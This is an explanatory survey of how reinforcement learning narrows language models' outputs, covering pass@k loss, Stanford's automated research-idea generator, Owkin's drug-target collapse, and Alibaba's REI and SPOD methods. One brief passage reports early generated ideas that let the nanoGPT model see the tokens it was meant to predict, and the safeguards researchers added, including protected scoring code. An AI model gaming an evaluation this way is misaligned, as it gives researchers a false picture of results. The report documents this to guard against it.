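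They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows its results on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
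| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Stopping early would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and nearly all of the original pass@256. The choice of algorithm made less difference than the length of training. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, and after comparable training, the models trained with three of them had a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on both sets of problems.

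Yue and colleagues conclude that training mainly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already write. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a starting model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a group of coding problems, the trained model failed four that the starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not. The trained model's solutions were also quite predictable under the starting model, although that test used only two problems.

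A weak model could guess some answers correctly in 256 attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school math, the starting model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding problems, where guessing rarely passes all the tests, showed the same pattern.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower than the starting model's. A higher temperature doesn't bring back the particular solutions that training made less likely.

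Pass@256 can fall even when the model can still produce a solution. If the solution's probability drops from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of seeing it in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. Training has then only changed the relative probabilities of the solutions, but the next round of search will probably miss this one, and sampling loss can make it rarer still.

NVIDIA's researchers argued in 2025 that such experiments stop too soon. They reported that their method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trains for many more steps, expanded the range of problems a model could solve. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* repeats that claim but also reports that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to decline. ProRL's successor, BroRL, increases the number of samples per problem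 instead of the number of steps. This approach fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training with 32 samples per problem gave a somewhat better pass@128 than training with eight, though still below the starting model's.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examines how reordering could make new problems solvable. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 12% of the time. The training makes it easy to find a solution that 256 attempts would almost certainly have missed before, even though the model could already do each step.

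*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can't make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. Language models give almost any text some small probability, so in practice "never" means "too rarely to appear in the samples", and correct answers can become more frequent during training. The survey concludes that training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has, but may add new ones on problems slightly too hard for the starting model.

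The total number of problems a model can solve can hide gains and losses that offset each other. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked only at problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made a significant share of them solvable, including some on a held-out benchmark, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve more and more problems that it could solve before. Limiting updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This suggests that much of the loss comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

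Wu, Xuan and colleagues also counted gains and losses separately, and found that more questions lost their correct solutions than gained one. Jin and colleagues' results show that the choice of average can affect whether training appears to expand the set of problems a model can solve. GRPO raised average pass@64 across five math benchmarks from 68.4% to 71.3%. That average gives every benchmark equal weight, so solving seven more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 raised it by more than solving 24 fewer of the 500 on MATH500 lowered it.

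The results may depend on scale. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off while pass@1 kept improving. The early rise supports the view that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. The plateau resembles the later stages of smaller runs, but without the decline that Yue and colleagues saw.

By 2026, there was good evidence that this training can make new problems solvable, and that a model can become more accurate while losing the ability to solve some problems it could solve before. The lost problems are mostly ones that the starting model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects such problems during training and found that most of its advantage came from not losing them. The evidence covers one model family and two math benchmarks. The paper recommends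 reporting how many problems a model could solve before training but not after, which neither entropy nor average accuracy shows.

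## Stanford's research-idea generator trained on experiment results

Checking a research idea takes much longer than comparing a math answer with the known solution, because someone has to turn the idea into code, run an experiment and measure the result. Chenglei Si, Zitong Yang and four colleagues at Stanford automated these steps in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* and used the results to train a language model that proposes ideas. Training improved the average idea but not the best one, and on one of their two tasks nearly all proposals ended up using one of two simple methods.

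### The executor and its two tasks

The automated executor takes a batch of ideas written in English and returns a score for each. A language model reads the idea and the existing program, then drafts ten sets of code edits in parallel. If a set can't be applied to the program, the model is given the error and can revise the edits up to twice. The executor uses the first set that can be applied, waits for free GPUs and runs the experiment. The edits can still contain bugs, and an experiment that crashes returns no result.

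One task is to speed up nanoGPT, a program that trains a language model with 124 million parameters. The task is based on a public contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time (a lower loss means the model predicts text better). To keep experiments about equally long, the researchers gave every run 25 minutes and used the reciprocal of the final loss as the reward.

The other task is to improve how GRPO trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems within a fixed time. The reward is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches during training. This task is called the math task below because GRPO also trains the idea generator.

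An idea could be anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture. During early development, some ideas changed the attention mechanism and let the nanoGPT model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers prevented this by having the model predict one token at a time in the final evaluation. On the math task, they kept the scoring code in a separate file that the executor could not edit.

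How often an idea's code runs successfully depends on which model writes it. The researchers sampled 50 ideas per task from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the same model implemented them, 84% ran successfully on the math task and 90% on nanoGPT, compared with 42% and 78% when GPT-5 implemented them.

### Higher average reward, no better maximum

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, to generate ideas. In every round, the model received the same prompt, which contained the existing program and a request for improvements. It wrote out its reasoning and then an idea, and only the idea went to the executor. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of zero.

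| | Math task | nanoGPT task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per round | 256 | 128 |
| GPUs per idea | 1 | 8 |
| Reward of the original program | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 (round 40) | 0.246 (round 68) |
| Highest reward in each round | No upward trend | No upward trend |

Even after training, the average proposal scored lower than the original program, because the average includes harmful changes and failed runs. The highest reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. A maximum depends on a single idea, so it is noisier than an average, and the noise could hide a small improvement. But the aim was to find an idea that clearly beat the existing program, and training did not make such ideas noticeably better.

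The researchers also read the proposals and found that the model had settled on a few simple ideas. On the nanoGPT task, two ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals before training and 119 of 128 at the end. One replaced RMSNorm, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, with LayerNorm, an older version of that step. The other evaluated a moving average of the network's recent checkpoints instead of the latest one.

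All other ideas combined therefore fell from 60% of proposals to 7%. If they all shrank by the same proportion, an idea that appeared twice in the first batch would appear in about one batch in five by the end. Two ideas already made up 40% of the model's proposals at the start.

Using a single prompt probably made the narrowing worse. When a model trains on many math problems, a method that does poorly on one problem can still earn rewards on another. Here, every idea competed in the same group in every round, so a method that scored below average had no other problem on which to earn rewards.

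### Why training favored simple ideas

The model's reasoning became much shorter during training, while the length of its ideas stayed about the same. In contrast, reasoning grew longer when DeepSeek trained its R1 model on math and code. To find out why, the researchers took the ideas from the first 20 rounds and compared the 30% with the longest reasoning to the 30% with the shortest. The ideas with longer reasoning consistently ran successfully less often.

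They propose the following explanation. Longer reasoning tends to produce more complicated ideas, which are harder to implement. An idea that fails gets a reward of zero, which is below the batch average, so GRPO makes the whole output less likely, including the reasoning that led to it. Short reasoning and simple ideas get above-average rewards more often and become more common. The next batch then contains fewer complicated ideas, so the executor has fewer chances to get one working.

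The comparison shows a correlation with reasoning length, and the researchers did not measure complexity directly. Their examples of failed ideas still fit the explanation, because most of the coding errors involved complicated changes or software packages that the executor could not install.

On the nanoGPT task, the reward strongly favored safe ideas. The best program in the paper reached a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. The original program's reward is 0.307, so failing lowers the reward about 27 times as much as the best known improvement raises it.

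Under GRPO's formula, the model could learn little more from a very good idea than from one that only matched the original program. Suppose every idea that ran in the first batch matched the original program. An average reward of 0.194 would then mean that 63% of the ideas ran. A failed idea would get an advantage of −1.31, one that matched the original program would get +0.76, and one as good as the best known idea would get only +0.84.

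Under the same assumption, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran could explain the whole improvement in average reward. The real figures must be different, since some ideas ran but made the program worse, and training may also have taught the model to avoid those. But the average reward could still rise a long way without the model proposing anything better than the original program.

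### A wrong objective or a weak executor

The paper suggests several possible causes. The starting model may not have been varied enough, and GRPO's objective gives no reward for exploring. The executor also failed to implement many promising ideas, which made the reward a noisy measure of their quality. A new training objective could address the missing reward for exploring, and a better executor could make the reward less noisy.

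Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that a search for a record needs one excellent result, not a high average, which counts against training for average reward. Suppose one idea would match the best known nanoGPT result but might fail to run, while another always runs but only matches the original program. The first idea has the higher average reward only if it runs more than 96% of the time. On the math task, where good ideas gain much more, the threshold is 69%.

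The better idea can be worth proposing even if it succeeds much less often. If 13 of 128 proposals used it and the executor could get it working only 10% of the time, there would be a 75% chance that at least one ran. Training for the best result would therefore reward the model for continuing to propose it.

The executor may be part of the problem, because many failures came from the implementation rather than the idea. Replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with GPT-5 as the implementer halved the share of Sonnet's math-task ideas that ran, even though the ideas were the same. If a stronger executor could run complicated ideas as reliably as simple ones, failed runs would no longer steer training away from complicated ideas.

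The same results can support either diagnosis. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked language models to choose the next step for research projects, including one whose results match the Stanford paper's. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the training objective because over 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to improve the executor because complicated ideas still failed more often. But the 90% figure is weak evidence about the training run, because it comes from Claude models implementing their own ideas on the nanoGPT task.

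Repeating the training with the same model and objective but a much stronger executor could separate the two causes. Complicated ideas should survive and the maximum reward should rise if the executor was the main problem. If the objective was the main problem, the proposals should still concentrate on a few ideas, though perhaps better ones. The opposite experiment would keep the executor and change only the objective.

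Researchers could also test this without new training by giving the failed ideas from the original run to a stronger executor and scoring the results. If none of them beat the best ideas that ran, the weak executor probably did little harm to the search. If several did, training had been steering the model away from the kind of ideas it was meant to find.

The available evidence suggests that a better executor would not be enough to prevent the narrowing. Reinforcement learning on math also narrows a model's solutions, even though nothing has to be implemented and the checker makes few mistakes. *REI* found that in Alibaba's experiments with research ideas, a more accurate verifier made the methods narrow faster, while the wording stayed varied. The narrowing therefore seems more likely to come from the objective, with the executor influencing which ideas the model settles on.

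### Three attempted fixes

The Stanford researchers tested three changes to the training on the math task and stopped each test early because they saw no clear gains.

The first method put ideas from the previous round and their results into the prompt. Each sample from the model was given different examples, which was meant to make the new ideas more varied. Rewards did not improve significantly in the early rounds.

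The second added a reward for longer outputs to keep the reasoning from shrinking. This worked, but the total reward did not rise. The length reward could reach 0.3, more than the average accuracy reward at the start of the main run, so a model could get a large reward just by writing more. The result suggests that short reasoning was more a symptom of the problem than its cause, since preserving the length did not lead to better ideas.

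The third penalized ideas that resembled the previous round's. It measured resemblance by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Average similarity stayed steady and the accuracy reward generally rose, but the results were not markedly better than in the main run.

This kind of penalty compares wording, so it can miss repeated methods. For example, "average the weights of recent checkpoints" and "evaluate an exponential moving mean of model parameters" describe almost the same idea, but they share only one of the 13 distinct words between them, which gives a similarity of 0.08.

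The researchers stopped these runs early, so the results don't show whether any of the changes would have prevented a later collapse. Narrowing that takes dozens of rounds to develop may not be visible in the first few. The researchers also did not report testing the changes on the nanoGPT task, which is where the published count of repeated ideas comes from.

### Searching with frozen models

The same paper tested an evolutionary search, which used the executor without training the idea generator. In the first round, a model generated a batch of new ideas. In later rounds, it produced part of each batch by combining earlier ideas that had beaten the original program. For the rest, the model was given a random selection of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. These new ideas made up half the batch at first, and their share shrank over time.

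The researchers ran this search for ten rounds with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, each of which also implemented its own ideas. The table shows the best results.

| | Math accuracy | Time for nanoGPT to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best program from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

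The human result on the math task comes from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The nanoGPT record comes from the public contest, where many people had improved on one another's work. The search chose its best programs using the same validation scores that the table reports, so the math result may be slightly too high. The researchers did not test whether the ideas also work with larger models or other data.

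Claude 4.5 Opus found the best nanoGPT program by combining several architecture changes with tuned settings and an average of recent checkpoints. Checkpoint averaging is also one of the two ideas that came to dominate Qwen3-30B's proposals. The idea was evidently useful, but a model that mostly proposes it alone is less likely to find the combination that makes a much better program.

Carrying results from round to round also worked better than sampling more ideas. With GPT-5 on the nanoGPT task, the researchers compared three rounds of search with up to 240 independent ideas. Both methods started at about the same level, but the search was clearly ahead from the second round on.

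The search itself also narrowed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found in an early round that a simpler algorithm than GRPO worked better on the math task, and every later round built on that finding. Sonnet reached 69.4% in the third round and did not improve after that. GPT-5 also stopped improving early, and only Opus kept finding better programs on both tasks.

Narrowing in this kind of search comes from the prompt and the schedule, since the model's weights don't change. Researchers can undo it by removing the earlier ideas from the prompt or asking for more new ones. In the training run, the weights themselves changed to favor two ideas, so a different prompt might not remove the preference.

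The two experiments used different models, so these results don't show that search is better than training. The search used some of the strongest models then available, while the training used a much smaller open one. Even without search, the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4% on the math task. But the training runs tested many more ideas, about 10,000 on the math task and about 8,700 on nanoGPT, compared with 500 and 800 in each search.

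A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model, give them the same executor and number of experiments, and compare the best idea from each. The researchers did not run their evolutionary search with Qwen3-30B, so there are no results for that model using search without training.

### Later experiments with stronger executors

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the training run with a stronger model or executor. The compute required may be one reason, since testing 8,700 nanoGPT ideas for 25 minutes each on eight GPUs would take about 29,000 GPU-hours if they all ran to the end. Yang's dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI*, describes the original experiment. Two later projects combined a small idea generator with a much stronger executor, but they also changed other parts of the training.

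Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, turned 1,000 AI papers into research tasks that a program can score. They trained Qwen3-8B to propose ideas and had GPT 5.6 Sol implement them on ten papers held out of training. A score of 0 matches the paper's own method, and 100 is typical of the leading models they tested.

The median idea's score rose from 41 before training to 84 after the model learned to imitate 1,000 examples from earlier research attempts, and to 106 after GRPO. Training on experiment results can therefore improve a small model's typical idea, even on new tasks, when the implementer is capable.

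This does not settle what happens in a repeated loop. Lu and colleagues ran GRPO on 1,500 ideas that already had scores, so the model did not propose new batches for testing as it learned. They also limited how far it could move from the imitation-trained model, and the ideas came from many different tasks. All three conditions make the kind of narrowing seen at Stanford less likely. If it did occur, it would not be visible in the median and mean scores they report, which also don't show whether the best ideas improved.

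*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) used a version of the nanoGPT contest. Qwen3.5-4B generated the ideas, and GPT 5.6 Terra wrote the code. Tian and Yang tested a training objective that penalizes each idea for the time it takes. It reached a lower loss than ordinary reinforcement learning in the same amount of time.

The setup also made it harder for the model to settle on one simple idea. The model started from many different programs, including past contest entries. Half were the best so far, and the other half were those with the most changed lines, to encourage larger changes. The researchers also told the model in its prompt that merely adjusting a setting counted as a wasted attempt. However, failed ideas got a penalty instead of a zero, which could make the model more cautious. The researchers compared the two objectives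 by their scores and not by the variety of ideas they produced, so the results don't show which of these measures, if any, kept the proposals varied.

### A drug-target generator that repeated one protein

Owkin's 2026 report *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes a similar collapse in biology. The company, which uses AI in drug development, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to propose proteins that new cancer drugs could target. After one pass through the training data, the model proposed the same protein, CXCR4, for every type of cancer.

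The reward came from a panel of language models with web search, not from experiments. The panel scored each proposal for novelty, scientific rationale, technical feasibility, likely development time and revenue. The proposals never had to run, so a weak executor can't explain the collapse. The judges may have given CXCR4 high scores. The novelty judge also compared proposals with published work, not with the model's other answers, so the model could repeat a target without losing points for it.

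Owkin had left out the KL penalty and reports that restoring it preserved the model's original variety. This fix may not work for other tasks, since a KL penalty lowered pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' math experiment.

After 60 training steps, the average score on new questions had risen from 0.47 to 0.63. GPT-5 without such training scored 0.57. These scores come from the company's own AI judges, which the company found less consistent on novelty and clinical feasibility than on other criteria. The report doesn't give the number of different targets before and after the penalty was restored, or a score for the best proposals.

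## Alibaba's idea generator: wording stays varied while methods narrow

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* reports a narrowing that its researchers noticed by reading their model's proposals. In *REI*, Muyu Zou, Xiang Feng and six colleagues at Alibaba measured this kind of narrowing more systematically, by sorting proposals into method families and tracking the families during training. The methods narrowed while the wording stayed almost as varied as before.

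Alibaba's reinforcement learning used a second model to predict how well each idea would work, instead of running the proposed code. Failed implementations therefore can't explain the narrowing, though they might explain it in Stanford's work.

### Learning from past code changes

REI stands for Repository Evolution-driven Ideation. Alibaba's code repositories record the changes its engineers make, and the company also had logs of the training runs that followed. The researchers collected more than 60,000 examples of changes to Alibaba's recommender systems from 24 repositories, including successes and failures.

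Training has three stages. A language model first learns to imitate changes that worked. A second model, the verifier, then learns from successes and failures to predict how useful a change will be. Finally, GRPO trains the idea generator on the verifier's scores. In use, the generator proposes eight ideas, the verifier ranks them, and a coding agent implements the best ones.

Most of the analysis of narrowing uses public data from the nanoGPT speed contest, which also supplied one of the Stanford tasks. The contest has separate tracks for a smaller and a larger model. The researchers trained a generator with 0.5 billion parameters on 79 changes from the smaller model's track. Of the 28 test prompts, 10 came from later in that track, and 18 came from the larger model's track to test whether training helped on a new task. Each prompt describes the current program and up to eight earlier changes,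 and the generator replies with a one-line proposal.

Each change in the contest data is labeled with one of the five families from the five-direction example. A separate language model sorted the generated ideas into the same families.

### Methods narrowed more than wording

During GRPO, token entropy and three measures of varied wording fell by 2% to 8%, with token entropy falling from 2.11 to 1.94. The method-level statistics changed more, by 18% to 29%. The average number of method families in a batch of eight ideas fell from 3.7 to 3.0, and the largest family grew from 3.9 ideas to 5.1 on average.

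Across all test prompts combined, the top family's share rose from 41.5% to 62.1%, a larger increase than within single batches. Before GRPO, different families led on different prompts, but afterwards the attention family led on nearly all of them. The model was therefore adapting its methods less to the program it was supposed to improve.

One prompt came from an early stage of the contest, when a run took 29.3 minutes. The next accepted change added weight decay, a standard optimizer setting, and saved 4.1 minutes. Before GRPO, one of the generator's eight ideas was an optimizer change. After GRPO, none of the eight were, and five were about attention.

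On the task used for training, both the average score and the best score in each batch of eight rose, whereas at Stanford the best idea in each round hadn't clearly improved. But Alibaba's scores are the verifier's own predictions, which GRPO trains the generator to raise. On the other track, the average fell slightly and the best score hardly changed.

The researchers also checked how often the top-ranked idea belonged to the same family as an accepted change. This match rate rose for the family that made up at least 40% of proposals and fell for the less common ones. Balancing the families in the training data did not prevent the narrowing.

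### Why token entropy missed it

A proposal's method may depend on only a few of its tokens. Suppose one token in a 25-token proposal determines the method family. If the entropy of that choice fell from 1.4 to 1.0, the average entropy over all the tokens would fall by only 0.016.

The table compares several training methods on the nanoGPT data. SPOD is the researchers' own remedy.

| Method | Change in token entropy | Change in entropy over families | Top family's share | Families per batch |
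|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 41.5% | 3.7 |
| GRPO | −8% | −24% | 62.1% | 3.0 |
| Entropy bonus | −15% | −27% | 64.3% | 3.0 |
| DAPO | −18% | −22% | 61.2% | 3.1 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | −15% | −9% | 52.2% | 3.4 |
| SPOD | −19% | +6% | 33.5% | 3.8 |

SPOD lost more than twice as much token entropy as GRPO, yet its methods became more varied. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models. Routine steps make up most of the tokens, so a model's tokens can become more predictable while its strategies remain diverse.

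The table is weaker evidence against entropy bonuses than it may seem. The bonus is meant to preserve token entropy, but the run with it lost more token entropy than plain GRPO. A better-tuned bonus might have preserved more methods. On Alibaba's recommender data, an entropy bonus kept the top family's share at 42.8%, close to the 42.0% before reinforcement learning, while GRPO raised it to 50.0%.

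### Why a more accurate verifier can speed up narrowing

If the verifier's mistakes caused the narrowing, a more accurate verifier should reduce it. To test this, the researchers added different amounts of random noise to the verifier's scores. They measured accuracy by how often the verifier ranked a pair of past changes correctly, so guessing would score 0.50.

The result was the opposite. The top family's final share of proposals rose with accuracy, from 49.1% at an accuracy of 0.55 to 58.8% at 0.67 and 62.5% at 0.83.

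One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose attention ideas score 0.2 higher than other ideas on average, and the standard deviation is also 0.2. Their lead is then one standard deviation. If noise doubles the standard deviation to 0.4, the same lead is only half a standard deviation, and each update moves the model less toward attention ideas.

Accuracy can also speed up narrowing among methods that are equally good. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a simplified version of GRPO in which a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. If $y_i$ is method $i$'s share of the correct answers, it changes at the rate

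$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \kappa\, y_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big), \qquad \kappa = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p) .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the share of wrong answers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $J$ measures the verifier's accuracy as the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

If three correct methods have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the sum of the squared shares is 0.46. Only the first method's share is above that, so it grows and the other two shrink. If half the answers are correct and the verifier misjudges 15% of both correct and incorrect answers, $J$ is 0.7, and the narrowing starts at 70% of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier.

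In this analysis, the correct method that was most common at the start eventually takes over as long as $J$ is positive, regardless of noise. *REI* compares the verifiers after the same amount of training, so the noisier ones may only have delayed the narrowing.

A more accurate verifier won't always have this effect. The three verifiers in the test had the same underlying preferences and differed only in noise. If the original verifier overrated attention, correcting that mistake would make it more accurate and reduce the pressure toward attention. Speed also depends on more than accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores.

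Deliberately using a noisy verifier would be a poor remedy. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and inverted the test results for a random 10% of its programs. This lowered the best validation score from 0.900 to 0.864. Inverting the results for whole groups of programs did less damage, but the noise in *REI* affected each idea separately.

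### SPOD: correcting for the family's usual score

SPOD (Semantic Prior Optimization and Debiasing) adjusts the rewards before GRPO uses them. Each proposal starts with a label for its family. The researchers calculate every family's average score $\mu_c$ on a fixed reference set of ideas, and use it to correct the reward $R_i$ of each new idea:

$$\varphi(c) = \frac{\mu_c - \bar\mu}{\sigma_\mu} , \qquad \tilde R_i = R_i - \beta\, s(G)\, \varphi(c_i) .$$

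$\bar\mu$ and $\sigma_\mu$ are the mean and standard deviation of the family averages, and $s(G)$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the current group. The strength $\beta$ is 1 in the main experiments. The best idea from each family in the group keeps its original score.

Suppose attention ideas average 0.70 on the reference set and each of the other four families averages 0.45. Then $\varphi$ is 2 for attention and −0.5 for the others. In the group below, $s(G)$ is 0.096, so SPOD subtracts 0.19 from attention ideas and adds 0.05 to optimizer ideas. It leaves the best idea of each type unchanged.

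| Idea | Score | Corrected score | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention A | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.57 | +1.97 |
| Attention B | 0.70 | 0.51 | +0.52 | −0.44 |
| Attention C | 0.70 | 0.51 | +0.52 | −0.44 |
| Attention D | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.52 | −1.27 |
| Optimizer A | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Optimizer B | 0.50 | 0.55 | −1.57 | −0.12 |

With SPOD, training still encourages the best attention idea most, but it now discourages the other three. The attention ideas' advantages add up to −0.19, compared with +2.09 under GRPO. The better optimizer idea's advantage changes from negative to positive.

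In families with low averages, the correction is a bonus. The best idea is exempt, so it doesn't get the bonus, and a slightly weaker idea in the same family can overtake it. In this group, that would happen if the two optimizer ideas had scored within about 0.05 of each other.

*REI* proves that the correction leaves quality differences within a family unchanged and multiplies the part of the advantage due to family averages by

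$$1 - \frac{\beta\, s(G)}{\sigma_\mu} .$$

The proof leaves out the exemption and assumes that GRPO still divides by the original standard deviation. In the example, the factor is 0.04, so the correction removes nearly all of attention's lead. In the paper, the factor is expected to lie between 0 and 1, but with $\beta$ at 1 it becomes negative whenever scores within a group vary more than the family averages do. The correction then puts the stronger families at a disadvantage.

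The researchers added the parts of SPOD one at a time. Labeling the families did not reduce the top family's share, which went from 62.1% to 64.3%. Correcting the rewards lowered it to 38.8%, and then exempting each family's best idea lowered it to 33.5%. Exempting the best three ideas instead of one made the method less effective.

### How much the added variety helped

On the nanoGPT benchmark, SPOD also scored higher than GRPO on the paper's measures of quality. At least one of eight ideas belonged to an accepted family for 91.3% of test prompts with SPOD, compared with 69.6% with GRPO. But this measure counts an idea as correct if its family matches, whether or not the idea would work, so a generator that always proposed one idea from each of the five families would score 100%.

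An idea can count as correct even when it only loosely matches the accepted answer. For the prompt whose accepted answer was weight decay, SPOD's top-ranked idea was to use a simple optimizer with larger steps, larger batches and a shorter warmup. It counted as correct because it also concerned the optimizer.

These results come from one random seed, and an appendix reports four more. Across all five, the top family's share averaged 35.5% with SPOD and 60.8% with GRPO. Individual seeds typically differed from these averages by 2 or 3 percentage points, so the effect on variety is well supported.

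The evidence that SPOD improves the top-ranked idea is weaker. With the first seed, that idea was in an accepted family on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for GRPO. Over five seeds, the averages were 40.0% and 29.6%, and GRPO did better on two of the five. SPOD's lead over the next best method on this measure was not statistically significant. Only 23 test prompts had a usable label, so one prompt changes the result by more than 4 points.

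A second benchmark uses 1,591 changes to the compiler for the Rust programming language, sorted into six families. Narrowing was much milder on this benchmark, where GRPO raised the top family's share from 23.3% to 26.2% and SPOD lowered it to 20.1%. SPOD also produced an idea in a correct family for the most prompts, 86.0% compared with 80.9% for GRPO. The labels rely on compile times measured for the original changes, not for the generated proposals.

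The researchers ran a replay simulation to estimate what variety is worth over many rounds. They listed past nanoGPT improvements by family, from largest gain to smallest. Each round, the simulation picks a family at random, using the trained model's proportions, and adds the next unused gain from that family's list to the total reward. After 30 rounds, the total was 246.5 for SPOD and 197.2 for GRPO.

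GRPO fell behind partly because it spent an average of nine rounds on families with no gains left. In the simulation, the model doesn't propose or test anything new, always finds the best remaining idea in a family, and can't learn that a family has no gains left. The simulation shows how concentration could hurt a search if gains run out in this way, but it doesn't show that they would in a real search.

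Alibaba also implemented ideas for its recommender system and trained the modified models. The table shows how often at least one of the top-ranked ideas reduced the loss.

| Source of ideas | Top idea | Top three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| REI without SPOD | 68% | 79% |
| REI with SPOD | 69% | 83% |

Most of the advantage over human experts and GPT-5.5 came from learning from the company's own repositories. SPOD added 1 point for the top idea and 4 for the top three. The larger gain with three tries is consistent with greater variety, but both gains are far smaller than the differences on the nanoGPT benchmark.

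The company then used REI for 20 rounds over two weeks. This improved the system's hit rate (how often its top 200 recommendations include relevant items) by 23.6%, and adding SPOD improved it by a further 4.2%. In a test with live traffic, the resulting system increased the value of sales by 4.86% and advertising revenue by 1.82%, but the test did not separate SPOD's contribution from the rest.

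### When a family deserves its lead

In the paper's model, a family's average is the sum of its real quality and the verifier's bias toward it. SPOD treats a high average as a bias to remove, so its correction shrinks both.

In the five-direction example, SPOD would penalize systems code because systems ideas succeed 90% of the time and the others only 50%. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and half the ideas in a group succeed. The correction would subtract 1 point from systems code and add 0.25 to the other families. A second successful systems idea would then get a reward of 0, while a failed optimizer idea would get 0.25. Alibaba's verifier gives graded scores, so its corrections may be less extreme.

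Some narrowing is also just a model learning what doesn't work. *BODHI* (2026) tested language models on mazes and found that reinforcement learning made them more certain in corridors, where there is no real choice of direction. A model that generates research ideas should likewise stop proposing methods that reliably fail.

Alibaba's data suggests that the results didn't justify at least some of the narrowing. Loss design was the most common family of methods in the recommender repositories, but the largest gains came more often from optimization and training infrastructure. GRPO still shifted more proposals toward loss design.

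### Doing without a fixed list of families

SPOD needs a list of method families and their average scores before training starts. If a new method doesn't fit any family on the list, either SPOD groups it with an existing one or someone has to add a new family.

The labels don't have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced 30% of them with wrong ones, the top family's share rose only from 33.5% to 35.7%. With 80% replaced, the labels carried no useful information and SPOD performed about the same as GRPO. Using two to eight families worked well, but the benefit disappeared with 184.

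In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed list by having a language model sort each group of solutions by strategy during training. They then divide each solution's advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of solutions in the group that use the same strategy and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 1, a correct solution that shares its strategy with five others keeps one-sixth of its advantage, while one with a unique strategy keeps all of it.

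On math, physics and medical questions, this generally improved pass@k compared with GRPO. On four of 20 competition problems, the trained model found more of the known human solution methods than the untrained model did. On the other 16, both found the same number.

The formula could be a problem for research ideas because it also applies to failures. A failed idea with a unique strategy gets its full negative advantage, while a failed idea that shares its strategy with five others gets only a sixth of its negative advantage. New research methods often fail at first, so the formula would discourage them more than familiar ones.

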